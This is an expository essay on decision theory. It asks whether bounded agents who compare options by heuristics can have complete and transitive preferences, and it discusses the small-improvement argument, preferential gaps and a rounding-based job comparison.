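# Can bounded agents that compare options by heuristics have complete and transitive preferences?

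## What do completeness and transitivity ask of an agent?

Decision theory studies how agents choose among options and how they ought to choose. Its standard account is expected-utility theory. If an agent's preferences satisfy a few conditions, called axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always ranks uncertain prospects by their probability-weighted average utility. Two of the axioms apply even without uncertainty. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options against each other. Transitivity requires an agent that ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, to rank x at least as high as z.

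Real agents have limited time, memory and precision, so they often compare options by coarse rules. A coarse rule can give no answer for some pairs, which violates completeness, and can rank other options in a cycle, which violates transitivity. Whether such agents can still satisfy both axioms depends a good deal on whether we apply the axioms to their values, the output of their comparisons, or their behaviour.

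### Preference, indifference and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation. Such an evaluation differs from a claim of fact and from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another.

A tenant has to decide between two flats at the same rent, a small central one and a large one forty minutes out by train. The basic relation is weak preference. The tenant weakly prefers the central flat to the outer one (written central ≽ outer) if the central flat is at least as good by her own standards. Three further relations can be defined from weak preference.

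- She strictly prefers the central flat (central ≻ outer) if she weakly prefers it to the outer flat and does not weakly prefer the outer flat to it.
- She is indifferent (central ∼ outer) if she weakly prefers each to the other.
- She has a preferential gap if she weakly prefers neither to the other.

Indifference and a gap in preferences can look the same from outside, since the tenant may shrug in either case. But only the indifferent tenant has weighed space against location and found that they balance.

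The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sorts gaps in preferences by how an agent could close them. In the first kind, the tenant has not yet thought about the commute, and doing so would lead her to exactly one ranking. In the second, further thought could settle the matter either way. In the third, no amount of thought would make space and location comparable, as may happen when someone has to say whether the death of two acquaintances is worse than the death of one friend. The first kind matters most for agents with little time, because a faster thinker with the same values would not have the gap. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) have this kind in mind when they drop the requirement of completeness in *Constructive Decision Theory*, noting that a decision maker may lack confidence in her tastes because she has not had time to think them through.

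### The axioms and their weaker relatives

Completeness requires that for any two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x. Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Completeness requires an agent to rank every pair of options. Ten flats make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. A tenant who can rely on transitivity may infer most of the rankings from a few, since a good sorting procedure can order a thousand items with fewer than 10,000 comparisons. She needs even fewer rankings for a single decision. If she knows that she prefers one flat to all the others, how the others rank among themselves doesn't affect which one she should rent. Hansson develops this point systematically in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*. He starts from the principles that preferences exist to guide choice and that an agent should avoid excessive effort in comparing options,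 and finds that guiding one decision requires much less than completeness and transitivity. The full axioms follow only under stronger assumptions.

Three weaker conditions will matter later.

- PI-transitivity: if x ≻ y and y ∼ z, then x ≻ z. (P stands for strict preference and I for indifference.)
- Transitivity of indifference: if x ∼ y and y ∼ z, then x ∼ z.
- Acyclicity: there is no series of options in which the agent strictly prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on, and then the last to the first.

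Transitivity of weak preference implies all three, even when the agent's preferences are incomplete. To prove PI-transitivity, suppose x ≻ y and y ∼ z. Transitivity gives x ≽ z. If z ≽ x also held, then y ≽ z and z ≽ x would give y ≽ x, which contradicts x ≻ y. So x ≻ z.

Acyclic preferences need not be transitive, as a standard example involving coffee shows. A thousand cups contain from 0 to 999 grains of sugar, each with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste a difference of one grain, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. She still strictly prefers the first cup to the last, so transitivity of indifference fails. If she notices only differences of 200 grains or more, PI-transitivity fails as well, because she strictly prefers 0 grains to 200 and is indifferent between 200 and 199, but is also indifferent between 0 and 199. Her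 preferences are still complete, and they are acyclic because every strict preference points towards less sugar. The tenant with a gap between two flats has incomplete preferences, but they may still be transitive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. Transitivity has firmer defenders. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared it to the transitivity of "longer than", without which it would be unclear what measuring length means. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) reports that when he notices a cycle among three of his preferences, he feels much the same discomfort as when he finds a contradiction among his beliefs, and then has no difficulty reversing one of the three. This is evidence about his own reactions, and he concedes that he could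 not really refute someone who felt otherwise.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem claims

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the result that makes completeness and transitivity important. It adds two more axioms and applies to lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities.

Continuity requires that if the agent strictly prefers x to y and y to z, then some lottery with a chance of x and a chance of z is exactly as good to the agent as y for certain. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged. If the tenant weakly prefers the central flat to the outer one, she must also weakly prefer a coin flip between the central flat and a houseboat to one between the outer flat and the houseboat, and vice versa.

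An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery P to lottery Q exactly when V(P) ≥ V(Q), where

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and P yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

The proof constructs utilities from preferences. It assigns utility 1 to the best outcome (say, a large central flat at the same rent) and 0 to the worst (no flat). The utility of the small central flat is the probability at which the tenant is indifferent between that flat for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Suppose the small central flat has utility 0.7 and the outer flat 0.6. A lottery with equal chances of the best flat and no flat has expected utility 0.5, so the tenant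 must rank it below both the small central flat and the outer flat. Continuity ensures that the probability defining each utility exists, and independence allows one to replace each flat with its equivalent lottery inside larger lotteries.

The search relies on completeness. If the tenant has a gap between the central flat and every such lottery with a probability from 0.6 to 0.8, no single number can represent that flat. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory for agents with such gaps.

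The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything. The utility numbers come from the agent's preferences. They can represent the preferences of a tenant who ranks flats by instinct as well as those of one who uses a spreadsheet, provided that her rankings fit the axioms. Economists often say that an agent behaves "as if" it maximised utility, because it may be doing something else. Utility also need not match money or any other measure of value. A person with $1,000 in savings can obey every axiom and still refuse to stake it all on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. Expected value theory, the view that options should be ranked by the probability-weighted average of the value of their outcomes, therefore needs a separate defence.

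The theorem is also no evidence that anyone has complete preferences, because it assumes completeness. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote the passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern introduce this assumption by asking readers to accept "for the moment" the picture of a person whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete".

### Bounded agents

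The four axioms don't account for the resources needed to arrive at a preference. Savage saw that this was awkward. In a 1967 remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, he imagines a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

A bounded agent is one whose time, memory, computation or precision limits how well it can evaluate options. Every known agent is bounded. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that the psychologist George Miller put the capacity of human short-term memory at about seven items in 1956, and that later work suggests it may be as low as four. A tenant comparing ten flats on six features has sixty details to consider, well above either figure.

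The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who objected in the 1950s to the textbook "economic man", who has complete information, perfect foresight and the ability to solve any optimisation problem. Economists had by then moved their attention from how people reason to what they choose, and Simon thought this was a mistake. He wanted a theory of behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. In chess, one of his examples, finding the best move by exhaustive search would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and he saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be much easier. His alternative was satisficing, which means going through the options and taking the first that meets a preset standard, called the aspiration level. For example, a satisficing tenant might take the first flat she sees with two rooms and a commute under forty-five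 minutes, without ranking the flats she has not seen.

Simon at first kept expected utility as the ideal. So did the statistician I. J. Good, who made a similar point in 1952 about the time and effort that thinking takes. Even Savage admits that nobody could plan a picnic by comparing every possible policy in advance, and he recommends applying the theory to small, artificially closed problems.

Philosophers disagree about how far such limits bear on what an agent ought to do. Some treat the unlimited reasoner as an idealized model, like frictionless motion in physics, that real agents should approximate as well as they can. Others hold that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, so they change the standard. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested in 1969 that a method that violates transitivity may be better after accounting for the difficulty of evaluation and the chance of error.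 Whether it is will depend on the method and the task.

Satisficing is a rule for when to stop looking for options, while a heuristic comparison is a rule for ranking them using only part of the available information or only a few grades of value. For example, an agent might compare flats by commuting time alone, or give each flat one to five stars and compare the stars.

### Evaluation, verdict and choice

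When an agent compares options by heuristics, its "preferences" can mean three things: how the options compare given everything it cares about, the results of its heuristic comparisons, or the choices it makes. Completeness and transitivity can each hold for one of these and fail for another.

An example by the philosopher George Schumm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this. A shopper compares boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The numbers below are the true appeal of each ball to the shopper, who values a box by its total. They are not Schumm's numbers, but they produce his pattern.

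| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose she compares the boxes two at a time, colour by colour, and misses any difference of a single point. Between boxes 1 and 2, she notices only that box 1 has the nicer red ball, so she prefers box 1. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. These strict preferences form a cycle, even though her underlying evaluation rates all three boxes equally and is complete and transitive.

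An agent's verdicts can also be complete and transitive when her evaluation of the options has many gaps. For example, a tenant who has no settled view of how to trade off space against location may still rank flats by commuting time.

Different procedures can also give different verdicts on the same pair. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Tversky and colleagues on two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When the experimenters asked 104 people to choose, 48% took the full clean-up. They gave another 170 people the same problem with one figure missing and asked what figure would make the programmes equally good. These answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases. Cailloux and Destercke, who define a preference as an attraction that stays stable when irrelevant features of the situation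 change, count such reversals as failures of completeness. On the definition above, the experiment shows only that verdicts depend on the question. The people may still have had a complete evaluation that one or both questions distorted.

An agent that has to choose will do so even if its preferences are incomplete. When the lease on her old place runs out, the tenant with a gap in her preferences signs for one flat or the other, perhaps by tossing a coin. She can even follow the sensible rule of never taking an option when she strictly prefers another available one. If there are finitely many options and her strict preferences are acyclic, the rule always leaves her something to take.

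Economists call it revealed preference when an observer reconstructs an agent's preferences from her behaviour. The simplest method counts x as at least as good as y whenever the agent chooses x from some set that also contains y. If the observer offers her every pair and insists on a choice each time, the resulting relation must be complete, because she chose something from each pair, but it need not be transitive. If she takes the central flat on one occasion and the outer flat on another, the observer will record indifference. But she may have had no ranking of the two flats either time, not even as equally good, or she may have changed her mind in between. The axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, so a change of mind violates neither of them.

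Some economists accept the consequence and hold that preferences are just patterns of choice. An agent then satisfies completeness trivially, whether or not it can compare the options. Others regard preferences as states of mind that help to produce choices. They can ask whether the tenant had a preference before she signed, but they must then explain how anyone could find out.

Savage tried to distinguish preference from indifference by choices alone. Loosely, he says, a person prefers f to g if she would decide on f when she had to take one of the two. He notes that this is inadequate, because a person who regards the two as equivalent will also decide on one of them. So he proposes adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one option, which an indifferent person should then choose. If the tenant was indifferent between the flats, she should take the outer one once its rent drops by a dollar.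 The weakness, as Savage admits, is that the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. A dollar too trivial for the tenant to notice would leave her undecided even if she had been indifferent. Savage rejects the alternative of asking her whether she decided haphazardly or from a definite feeling of preference, because he wants to determine what a person prefers from her decisions, not from introspection.

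Savage uses a single relation, "is not preferred to", and his first postulate requires it to be complete and transitive. Completeness follows because nobody prefers f to g and g to f at the same time. If an agent prefers neither of two options, they count as equivalent. Savage considered letting some pairs be incomparable and conjectured that this would prove a "blind alley", though he added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question.

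Suppose that the tenant has a gap between the two flats, and that taking a dollar off the outer flat's rent does not close it. She does not prefer the cheaper outer flat to the central one, or the central one to the outer flat at full rent, but she does prefer the cheaper outer flat to the same flat at full rent. On Savage's relation, what looked like a failure of completeness is then a failure of transitivity. The small-improvement argument uses the same three comparisons.

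## How does the small-improvement argument work?

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that a rational agent can have incomplete preferences. The usual example goes back to Joseph Raz. A woman could become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and she prefers neither career to the other. Suppose the legal career paid $1,000 a year more. She would prefer it to the original legal career, but she still wouldn't prefer it to the clarinettist's. If she had been indifferent between the two original careers, she should prefer the better-paid legal career to the clarinettist's. Since she doesn't, she was not indifferent, and because she had no strict preference either, she has a preferential gap between the two original careers.

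### The premises

Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* sets out the standard form of the argument as follows, where L is the legal career, L+ is the same career with the raise, and C is the clarinettist's career.

1. She prefers neither L to C nor C to L.
2. L+ ≻ L.
3. She does not prefer L+ to C.
4. If L+ ≻ L and L ∼ C, then L+ ≻ C. (This is an instance of PI-transitivity.)
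5. So she is not indifferent between L and C. If she were, lines 2 and 4 would give L+ ≻ C, which line 3 denies.
6. So, by lines 1 and 5, she has a gap between L and C.

Hardly anyone disputes line 2, since the raise changes only her pay. Lines 1 and 3 depend on the details of the case. In her version, the philosopher Ruth Chang compares a career in law with one in philosophy, and asks readers to imagine whatever details make it most plausible that neither is better. She then adds $1,000 to the legal salary and finds that this need not make law the better career. A large enough raise presumably would, but the argument requires only one real improvement that is too small to do so.

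The premises also have to be about rational agents. An orthodox decision theorist can accept as psychology that people get stuck between careers and that adding $1,000 to one option doesn't always settle the choice, but still hold that a fully rational person would not get stuck this way.

A second version of the argument is about value. It replaces strict preference with "better than" and indifference with "equally good." The logic is the same, but the conclusion is about the careers rather than the woman's attitude to them.

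### From Savage to Chang

Savage's bonus test already contains the central idea, that a small bonus should tip an indifferent person. The later argument is that if the bonus did not tip her, she was not indifferent. Savage did not draw that conclusion.

Ronald de Sousa first presented the argument in 1974, in a passage that Raleigh quotes. De Sousa imagines a woman who seems indifferent between keeping her virtue and receiving $1,000. According to the axioms, she must then prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she doesn't. De Sousa first describes this as a violation of the transitivity of indifference, because she is indifferent between her virtue and either sum but prefers the larger sum to the smaller. He then says he would prefer to call the alternatives incomparable, which gives up completeness instead of transitivity.

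Raz's version, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), concerns value. He treats the pattern as a mark of incomparability, which he calls "incommensurability". Two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and there could be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. On this view, there is no truth about how the legal career ranks against the musical one.

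Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but she holds that they are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, parity. The small-improvement argument is only the first half of her case, since it excludes equality without showing that the options can be compared. To show that they can, she starts from a pair that anyone can rank, such as Mozart and a hopeless artist, compared for creativity. She then imagines the artist improving a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no such small change could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. This reasoning resembles the sorites paradox, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and a defender of incomparability can resist it for that reason. Derek Parfit and James Griffin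 had proposed similar relations in the 1980s under the names "rough comparability" and "rough equality".

Joshua Gert suggested defining parity through preferences, and Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, develops the idea. To call one option better is to claim that people ought to prefer it, and to call two options equally good is to claim that people ought to be indifferent between them. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. If this is right, people can have complete preferences even when law and music are on a par. One person may prefer law and another music without either making a mistake. The value version of the argument can therefore succeed without showing that any particular agent's preferences are incomplete.

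Chang also applies parity to preferences, and argues that decision theorists have overlooked a fourth attitude that people can take towards two options. This attitude counts as a preferential gap, since a gap is the absence of both strict preference and indifference. Chang describes the gap differently from Raz, but completeness fails on both views.

Other philosophers attribute the pattern to vagueness. John Broome argues that in alleged cases of incomparability, it is indeterminate whether one option is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The small improvement argument, epistemicism and incomparability*, argue that if vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, the options in these cases are comparable. One career would be better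 or the two would be equal, but we could not find out which.

### Why a single number cannot fit the pattern

Expected value theory assigns every option a number, V. If neither career is better, then V(L) = V(C). The raise makes V(L+) greater than V(L), so V(L+) is also greater than V(C), and the legal career with the raise must be better than the musical one. Lines 1, 2 and 3 therefore cannot all be true under a theory of this form.

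Any improvement, however small, breaks an exact tie. If V(L) and V(C) are both 100, a raise that adds 0.001 to one of them breaks the tie, just as a raise that adds 50 would. Even a one-in-a-million chance of an extra dollar, worth a ten-thousandth of a cent on average, would be enough. This is why the careers example is awkward for the theory.

The problem arises for any theory that ranks options by giving each one a number, whatever the number measures, and it has little to do with probability. It also arises, less directly, for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which does not apply to the woman if her preferences have a gap.

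A defender of expected value theory has to deny one of the premises. Careers differ in so many ways that an exact tie would be a remarkable coincidence, so the defender would most naturally deny line 1. On this view, one career was slightly better, but the woman's comparison was not precise enough to tell her which. If the musical career was better by more than the raise is worth, the raise should not have made her prefer the other career.

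### Where transitivity enters

The argument uses PI-transitivity at line 4, though some versions make this harder to see. Chang's 2017 version relies instead on a principle of substitution, under which we can always replace an item in a comparison with an equally good one. If L+ is better than L, and L and C are equally good, we can replace L with C and conclude that L+ is better than C, but this inference is itself an application of PI-transitivity.

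Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter went further and claimed that their version did not involve transitivity at all. They assume that L = C, substitute L for C in "L+ is not better than C", and get "L+ is not better than L", which contradicts line 2. They say that first-order logic is enough to justify these steps. That would be true if "=" meant identity, because L and C would then be two names for the same thing. But a lawyer's career and a clarinettist's are different things, so "=" can only mean that they are equally good. As Raleigh points out, it is a substantive assumption that equally good things can be swapped in this way.

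It fails for the coffee drinker who notices only differences of at least 200 grains of sugar. She cannot tell a cup with 199 grains from one with 200, but she cannot swap them when she compares them with an unsweetened cup, because she can tell only the 200-grain cup from the unsweetened one.

One could try to secure the principle by definition. Broome has suggested that "x and y are equally good" should mean that neither is better, that anything better than x is better than y, and that anything worse than x is worse than y. By this definition L and C are not equally good, because L+ is better than L but not better than C. The small-improvement argument then needs no further premise about transitivity. But someone who thought that the woman was indifferent between the careers can agree that she lacks this demanding kind of indifference and still say that she has the ordinary kind, in which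 she weakly prefers each career to the other.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, similarly stipulates that a gap must survive at least some small worsening of one option, which he calls a "souring". If every souring of one option would make the agent prefer the other, he counts her as indifferent. He adopts this stipulation because, if we took an agent whose preferences satisfy expected-utility theory and replaced all her indifference with gaps, it would be hard to find any practical difference. The stipulation makes the small-improvement pattern a convenient test for gaps, but the test cannot persuade anyone who believes that indifference may also survive small changes.

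### Three kinds of small amendment

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly how much transitivity the argument needs. They observe that nothing in it depends on making an option better. One could also make the option slightly worse, or change it in a way that leaves the agent indifferent. In all three cases the agent starts with no strict preference between L and C, and the conclusion is that she has a gap between them.

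| Change to L | Pattern | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, L+ | L+ ≻ L, but not L+ ≻ C | PI-transitivity |
| Deterioration, L− | L ≻ L−, but not C ≻ L− | IP-transitivity: if x ∼ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z |
| Neutral variant, L′ | L′ ∼ L, but L′ ≻ C or C ≻ L′ | Transitivity of indifference |

The deterioration could be a slightly less successful legal career. The woman prefers the original legal career to this one, but she does not prefer the clarinettist's career to it.

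In the example of a neutral variant, a music lover prefers neither a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde* nor Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009 to the other. She is indifferent between that concert and Dylan's second one in Amsterdam, but she strictly prefers the second concert to the opera because of one song that Dylan sang only on that night. This example is less convincing than the one about careers, because if one song can put the second concert ahead of the opera, it should presumably put it ahead of the first concert as well.

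Van Hees and colleagues prove that, given one of these patterns, the agent has a gap between L and C if and only if her preferences among the three options satisfy the matching condition. The argument we have already seen shows that the condition implies the gap. The converse is nearly trivial, because if she has a gap between L and C, she is not indifferent between them, and the condition is satisfied because it has nothing to apply to. So, given the pattern, anyone who doubts PI-transitivity for these three options has just as much reason to doubt the gap.

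Often the agent has no strict preference between C and either version of the legal career, as in de Sousa's example. The transitivity of indifference is then enough to show that there is a gap somewhere. If she were indifferent between L and C and between C and L+, she would have to be indifferent between L and L+, which she isn't. But this reasoning doesn't show which of the two pairs has the gap.

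For many purposes it doesn't matter which pair of options is unranked. For example, a critic who attacks cost–benefit analysis because some options cannot be ranked needs only one such pair. Van Hees and colleagues therefore consider a weaker argument, which concludes only that the agent's ranking of the three options is incomplete. This argument requires Suzumura consistency, a condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976.

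An agent is Suzumura consistent if she never strictly prefers y to x when a chain of weak preferences leads from x to y. Suppose she weakly prefers x to z and z to y. Transitivity would require her to weakly prefer x to y. Suzumura consistency requires only that she not strictly prefer y to x, so she may leave the pair unranked. If her preferences are complete, she cannot leave it unranked, and the two conditions are equivalent. The weaker condition could help an agent with little time, because she can meet it without working out every ranking that follows from those she already has.

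In the proof for a small improvement, the woman strictly prefers L+ to L and has no strict preference between L and C. So she either has a gap between L and C or is indifferent between them. If she has a gap, her ranking is incomplete. Suppose instead that she is indifferent, so that she weakly prefers L to C. If she also weakly preferred C to L+, a chain of weak preferences would lead from L through C to L+, and Suzumura consistency would forbid her strict preference for L+ over L. She has that strict preference, so she does not weakly prefer C to L+. She does not weakly prefer L+ to C either, because without the reverse preference she would then strictly prefer L+ to C, which line 3 of the argument denies. Her ranking therefore has a gap between L+ and C.

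All of this shows what follows if the agent satisfies some condition of consistency. Van Hees and colleagues then ask what an observer could conclude from the pattern alone. The woman might have the following preferences:

L ∼ C, C ∼ L+, L+ ≻ L.

She has ranked every pair, so her preferences are complete. Only one of them is strict, so they cannot contain a cycle of strict preferences. She can choose either L+ or C, since each is at least as good as every other option. Van Hees and colleagues therefore deny that the pattern shows that preferences are incomplete or prevents an agent from choosing a best option.

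The result is correct, but it doesn't refute someone who accepts PI-transitivity, because by the theorem above these preferences violate that condition. The result also covers only one set of three options at a time. Van Hees and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent faces several overlapping patterns of this kind.

They suggest that if the pattern is a sign of trouble for rational choice, it may be so only for an agent whose preferences are complete. Such an agent weakly prefers L to C and C to L+, but strictly prefers L+ to L. Cycles like this can expose her to a money pump, a series of trades that she finds acceptable but that leaves her worse off. Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles.

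### The argument in reverse

Raleigh turns the possibility of complete preferences into an argument of its own. He keeps the first three lines and replaces PI-transitivity with completeness:

- The woman prefers neither L to C nor C to L. By completeness, she is therefore indifferent between them.
- She prefers L+ to L, and she does not prefer L+ to C.
- So L+ ≻ L and L ∼ C, but not L+ ≻ C. PI-transitivity fails.

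This argument is just as valid as the original. The three premises about careers, PI-transitivity and completeness cannot all be true, and logic does not determine which of them to give up. Raleigh calls the logical point elementary and finds it strange that almost nobody had made it. The one exception he knows of is a 2010 footnote by Caspar Hare. The small-improvement argument counts against completeness only for readers who already trust transitivity more than completeness, though textbooks present it as a simple objection to completeness.

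One can also keep both axioms and reject the premises. Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in judging that neither career is better, that the raise is an improvement, and that the improved legal career is still not better than the musical one. She should judge only that she is uncertain how the careers compare. This would preserve standard decision theory, but Regan must then say that there is still something for the woman to be uncertain about, even if she has thought about both careers for years.

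### When the reasons for the premises conflict

Raleigh objects that the argument gives no reason to trust PI-transitivity. Gustafsson and Espinoza (2010), in *Conflicting reasons in the small-improvement argument*, grant that there may be reasons to believe each premise taken alone, but argue that these reasons conflict and so do not support believing all the premises together. This objection is weaker than the claim that PI-transitivity is false.

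An example from Gustafsson's later book shows how such a conflict could arise. Someone can choose a free trip to Austin, a free trip to Boston, or the same Boston trip for $1. She prefers the free Boston trip to the $1 one. But it may seem reasonable for her to be indifferent between the Austin trip and either Boston trip, since a dollar hardly matters beside the difference between two cities. If that is reasonable, these preferences are a counterexample to transitivity. Similarly, one natural reason to accept that a $1,000 raise need not settle the choice between law and music is that $1,000 hardly matters beside the difference between two lives. This reason supports line 3 of the argument but seems to count against line 4.

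Defenders of the argument could answer that the raise fails to settle the matter because the woman cannot weigh the two careers against each other at all, not because it is too small to care about. That would remove the conflict, but it assumes that her preferences have a gap, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

Erik Carlson replied to Gustafsson and Espinoza in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), arguing that modifying one of the two main premises avoids the conflict. If he is right, their objection shows only that the argument's standard wording is faulty.

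The small-improvement argument might not need full PI-transitivity. Gustafsson uses a weaker condition for another purpose: if an agent is indifferent between x and y, and we make y worse in one respect she cares about and better in none, then she must strictly prefer x to the worsened y. The corresponding condition for improvements would be enough for the career example, since L+ differs from L only in pay. PI-transitivity is much stronger because it also covers options that differ in many ways at once. But Gustafsson acknowledges that his condition is a special case of transitivity and that examples like the trip to Boston also count against it.

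### Which axiom has better support?

Anyone who uses the small-improvement argument against completeness needs a reason to prefer transitivity that does not depend on completeness. This excludes the money pump, which many people regard as the best argument for transitivity. Gustafsson defends both axioms with money pumps, but he first argues for completeness without using the other axioms, then uses completeness to argue for transitivity. Someone who accepted transitivity because of his argument, and then rejected completeness because of the two careers, would have rejected one of her own premises. Raleigh says the same about money-pump arguments for transitivity in general.

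A more promising defence appeals to the meaning of "better". A relation that isn't transitive cannot put options in even a partial order, and it is hard to see how a relation that does not order things could be a comparison of how good they are. Larry Temkin answers that if an option's value depends on what we compare it with, there is no reason to expect comparisons to be transitive. But that view of value is a large claim, and few people would accept it just to explain why someone cannot choose between law and music.

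The evidence from language is mixed. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl use the way we talk about comparisons to argue that preferences are necessarily complete. Broome thought the linguistic evidence supports transitivity but not completeness. Even the transitivity of equality can be disputed. In *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson discuss the claim that one drop of water cannot affect how much a thirsty person suffers. They give an argument that equal suffering is transitive, which would count against the claim, and then suggest how the claim's defenders could resist the argument.

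There are also well-known counterexamples to transitivity. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses one by Stuart Rachels. It begins with a year of excruciating agony, followed by a hundred years of slightly milder pain. Each later item lasts a hundred times as long as the one before and hurts slightly less, until the series ends with 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each item seems worse than the one before it, yet the year of agony seems worse than the last item. If these judgements are all correct, "better than" is cyclic. The reverse argument needs much less than this, only a failure of PI-transitivity. Rachels's series would also refute acyclicity, which van Hees and colleagues keep in order to guarantee a best option.

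The sugar-grain example fits the reverse argument better because it involves no cycle. But the drinker cannot taste small differences, so her verdicts could plausibly violate transitivity. Her standards are less likely to violate it, because by those standards less sugar is always better.

Completeness has weaker support. One argument is that economists who identify preferences with choices need it, but Isaac Levi objected that assuming completeness for this reason begs the question. Raleigh quotes Aumann as saying that completeness is perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and that it inaccurately describes real life and is hard to accept even as an ideal.

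Gustafsson proposes that a preference is a disposition to arrive at a certain ranking if one were to compare the options. Completeness then requires only a procedure that would produce a ranking for any pair, just as a calculator uses a small procedure to add any two numbers instead of storing every sum. This is a good reply to the common complaint that a limited mind cannot have complete preferences because it cannot store a ranking of every pair of options. It works for pairs that nobody has considered, but it doesn't help with the two careers, because the woman has already compared them and her procedure has not produced a ranking.

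Despite his criticism, Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is closer than completeness to the ordinary idea of choosing rationally. That seems right for an agent's evaluation of her options, given everything she cares about, but it is much less clear for the verdicts of a coarse procedure. A rule that treats two options as tied whenever there is no noticeable difference between them ranks every pair, so it satisfies completeness, but it can easily violate PI-transitivity. If the woman compares careers by such a rule, the reverse argument describes her verdicts correctly, but those verdicts don't show whether her evaluation is complete.

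## Can coarse comparison explain insensitivity to small improvements?

An agent can have exact values for all its options and still show the small-improvement pattern if it compares the options less precisely than it values them. Defenders of expected value theory could explain the woman's hesitation between law and music this way.

### A job comparison rounded to the nearest ten

Suppose an agent values three jobs as follows, with each dollar of annual pay worth 0.01 points.

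| Job | Exact value | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 100 |
| A+ (job A with $1 more) | 98.01 | 100 |
| B | 102 | 100 |

The agent has no access to the exact values. If two jobs differ only in pay, it prefers the better-paid one. Otherwise, it estimates each job's value to the nearest 10 and compares the estimates. So it prefers A+ to A but judges B to be tied with each of them. These verdicts match the premises about the two careers, even though the exact values rank B first, then A+, then A.

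If the agent rounded every job, with no exception for pay, A and A+ would tie as well, and its verdicts would be complete and transitive, because rounding sorts options into ordered bands. The pattern appears only because the agent compares similar jobs more finely than dissimilar ones. This is a sensible way to save effort, and people plausibly do the same. The woman can see at once that the raise improves the legal career, but to compare that career with the clarinettist's, she has to weigh one whole life against another.

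### What a tie means

Whether the agent violates completeness or transitivity depends on how we interpret its ties.

If a tie means indifference, the agent ranks every pair, so its preferences are complete. But it prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, so PI-transitivity requires it to prefer A+ to B. It is indifferent between those two as well, so PI-transitivity fails.

If a tie between different kinds of job instead means "no verdict", the agent's preferences are incomplete but transitive. Suppose it prefers x to y and y to z. It never prefers a job with a lower rounded value, so x's rounded value is at least as high as z's. If x's is higher, the agent prefers x to z. If they are equal, y's is the same too, so both preferences must come from the rule about pay. The three jobs then differ only in pay, and x pays more than z, so the agent again prefers x to z.

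The agent could also break ties by salary. Suppose A pays $60,000 and B pays $55,000. Ranking jobs by rounded value and then by pay puts A+ first, then A, then B. This order is complete and transitive, but it depends on a minor attribute. It also puts B last, although B is the best job by exact value, which already accounts for its lower salary. If B had happened to pay more, the same rule would have put it first.

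| Treatment of ties | A and B | A+ and B | Complete? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | A ∼ B | A+ ∼ B | Yes | No |
| No verdict | Gap | Gap | No | Yes |
| Higher salary wins | A ≻ B | A+ ≻ B | Yes | Yes |
| Exact values | B ≻ A | B ≻ A+ | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are both completions of the "no verdict" relation, since they keep all its strict preferences and fill its gaps. A different job is best in each, and only the exact values, not the agent's coarse verdicts, determine which completion is correct.

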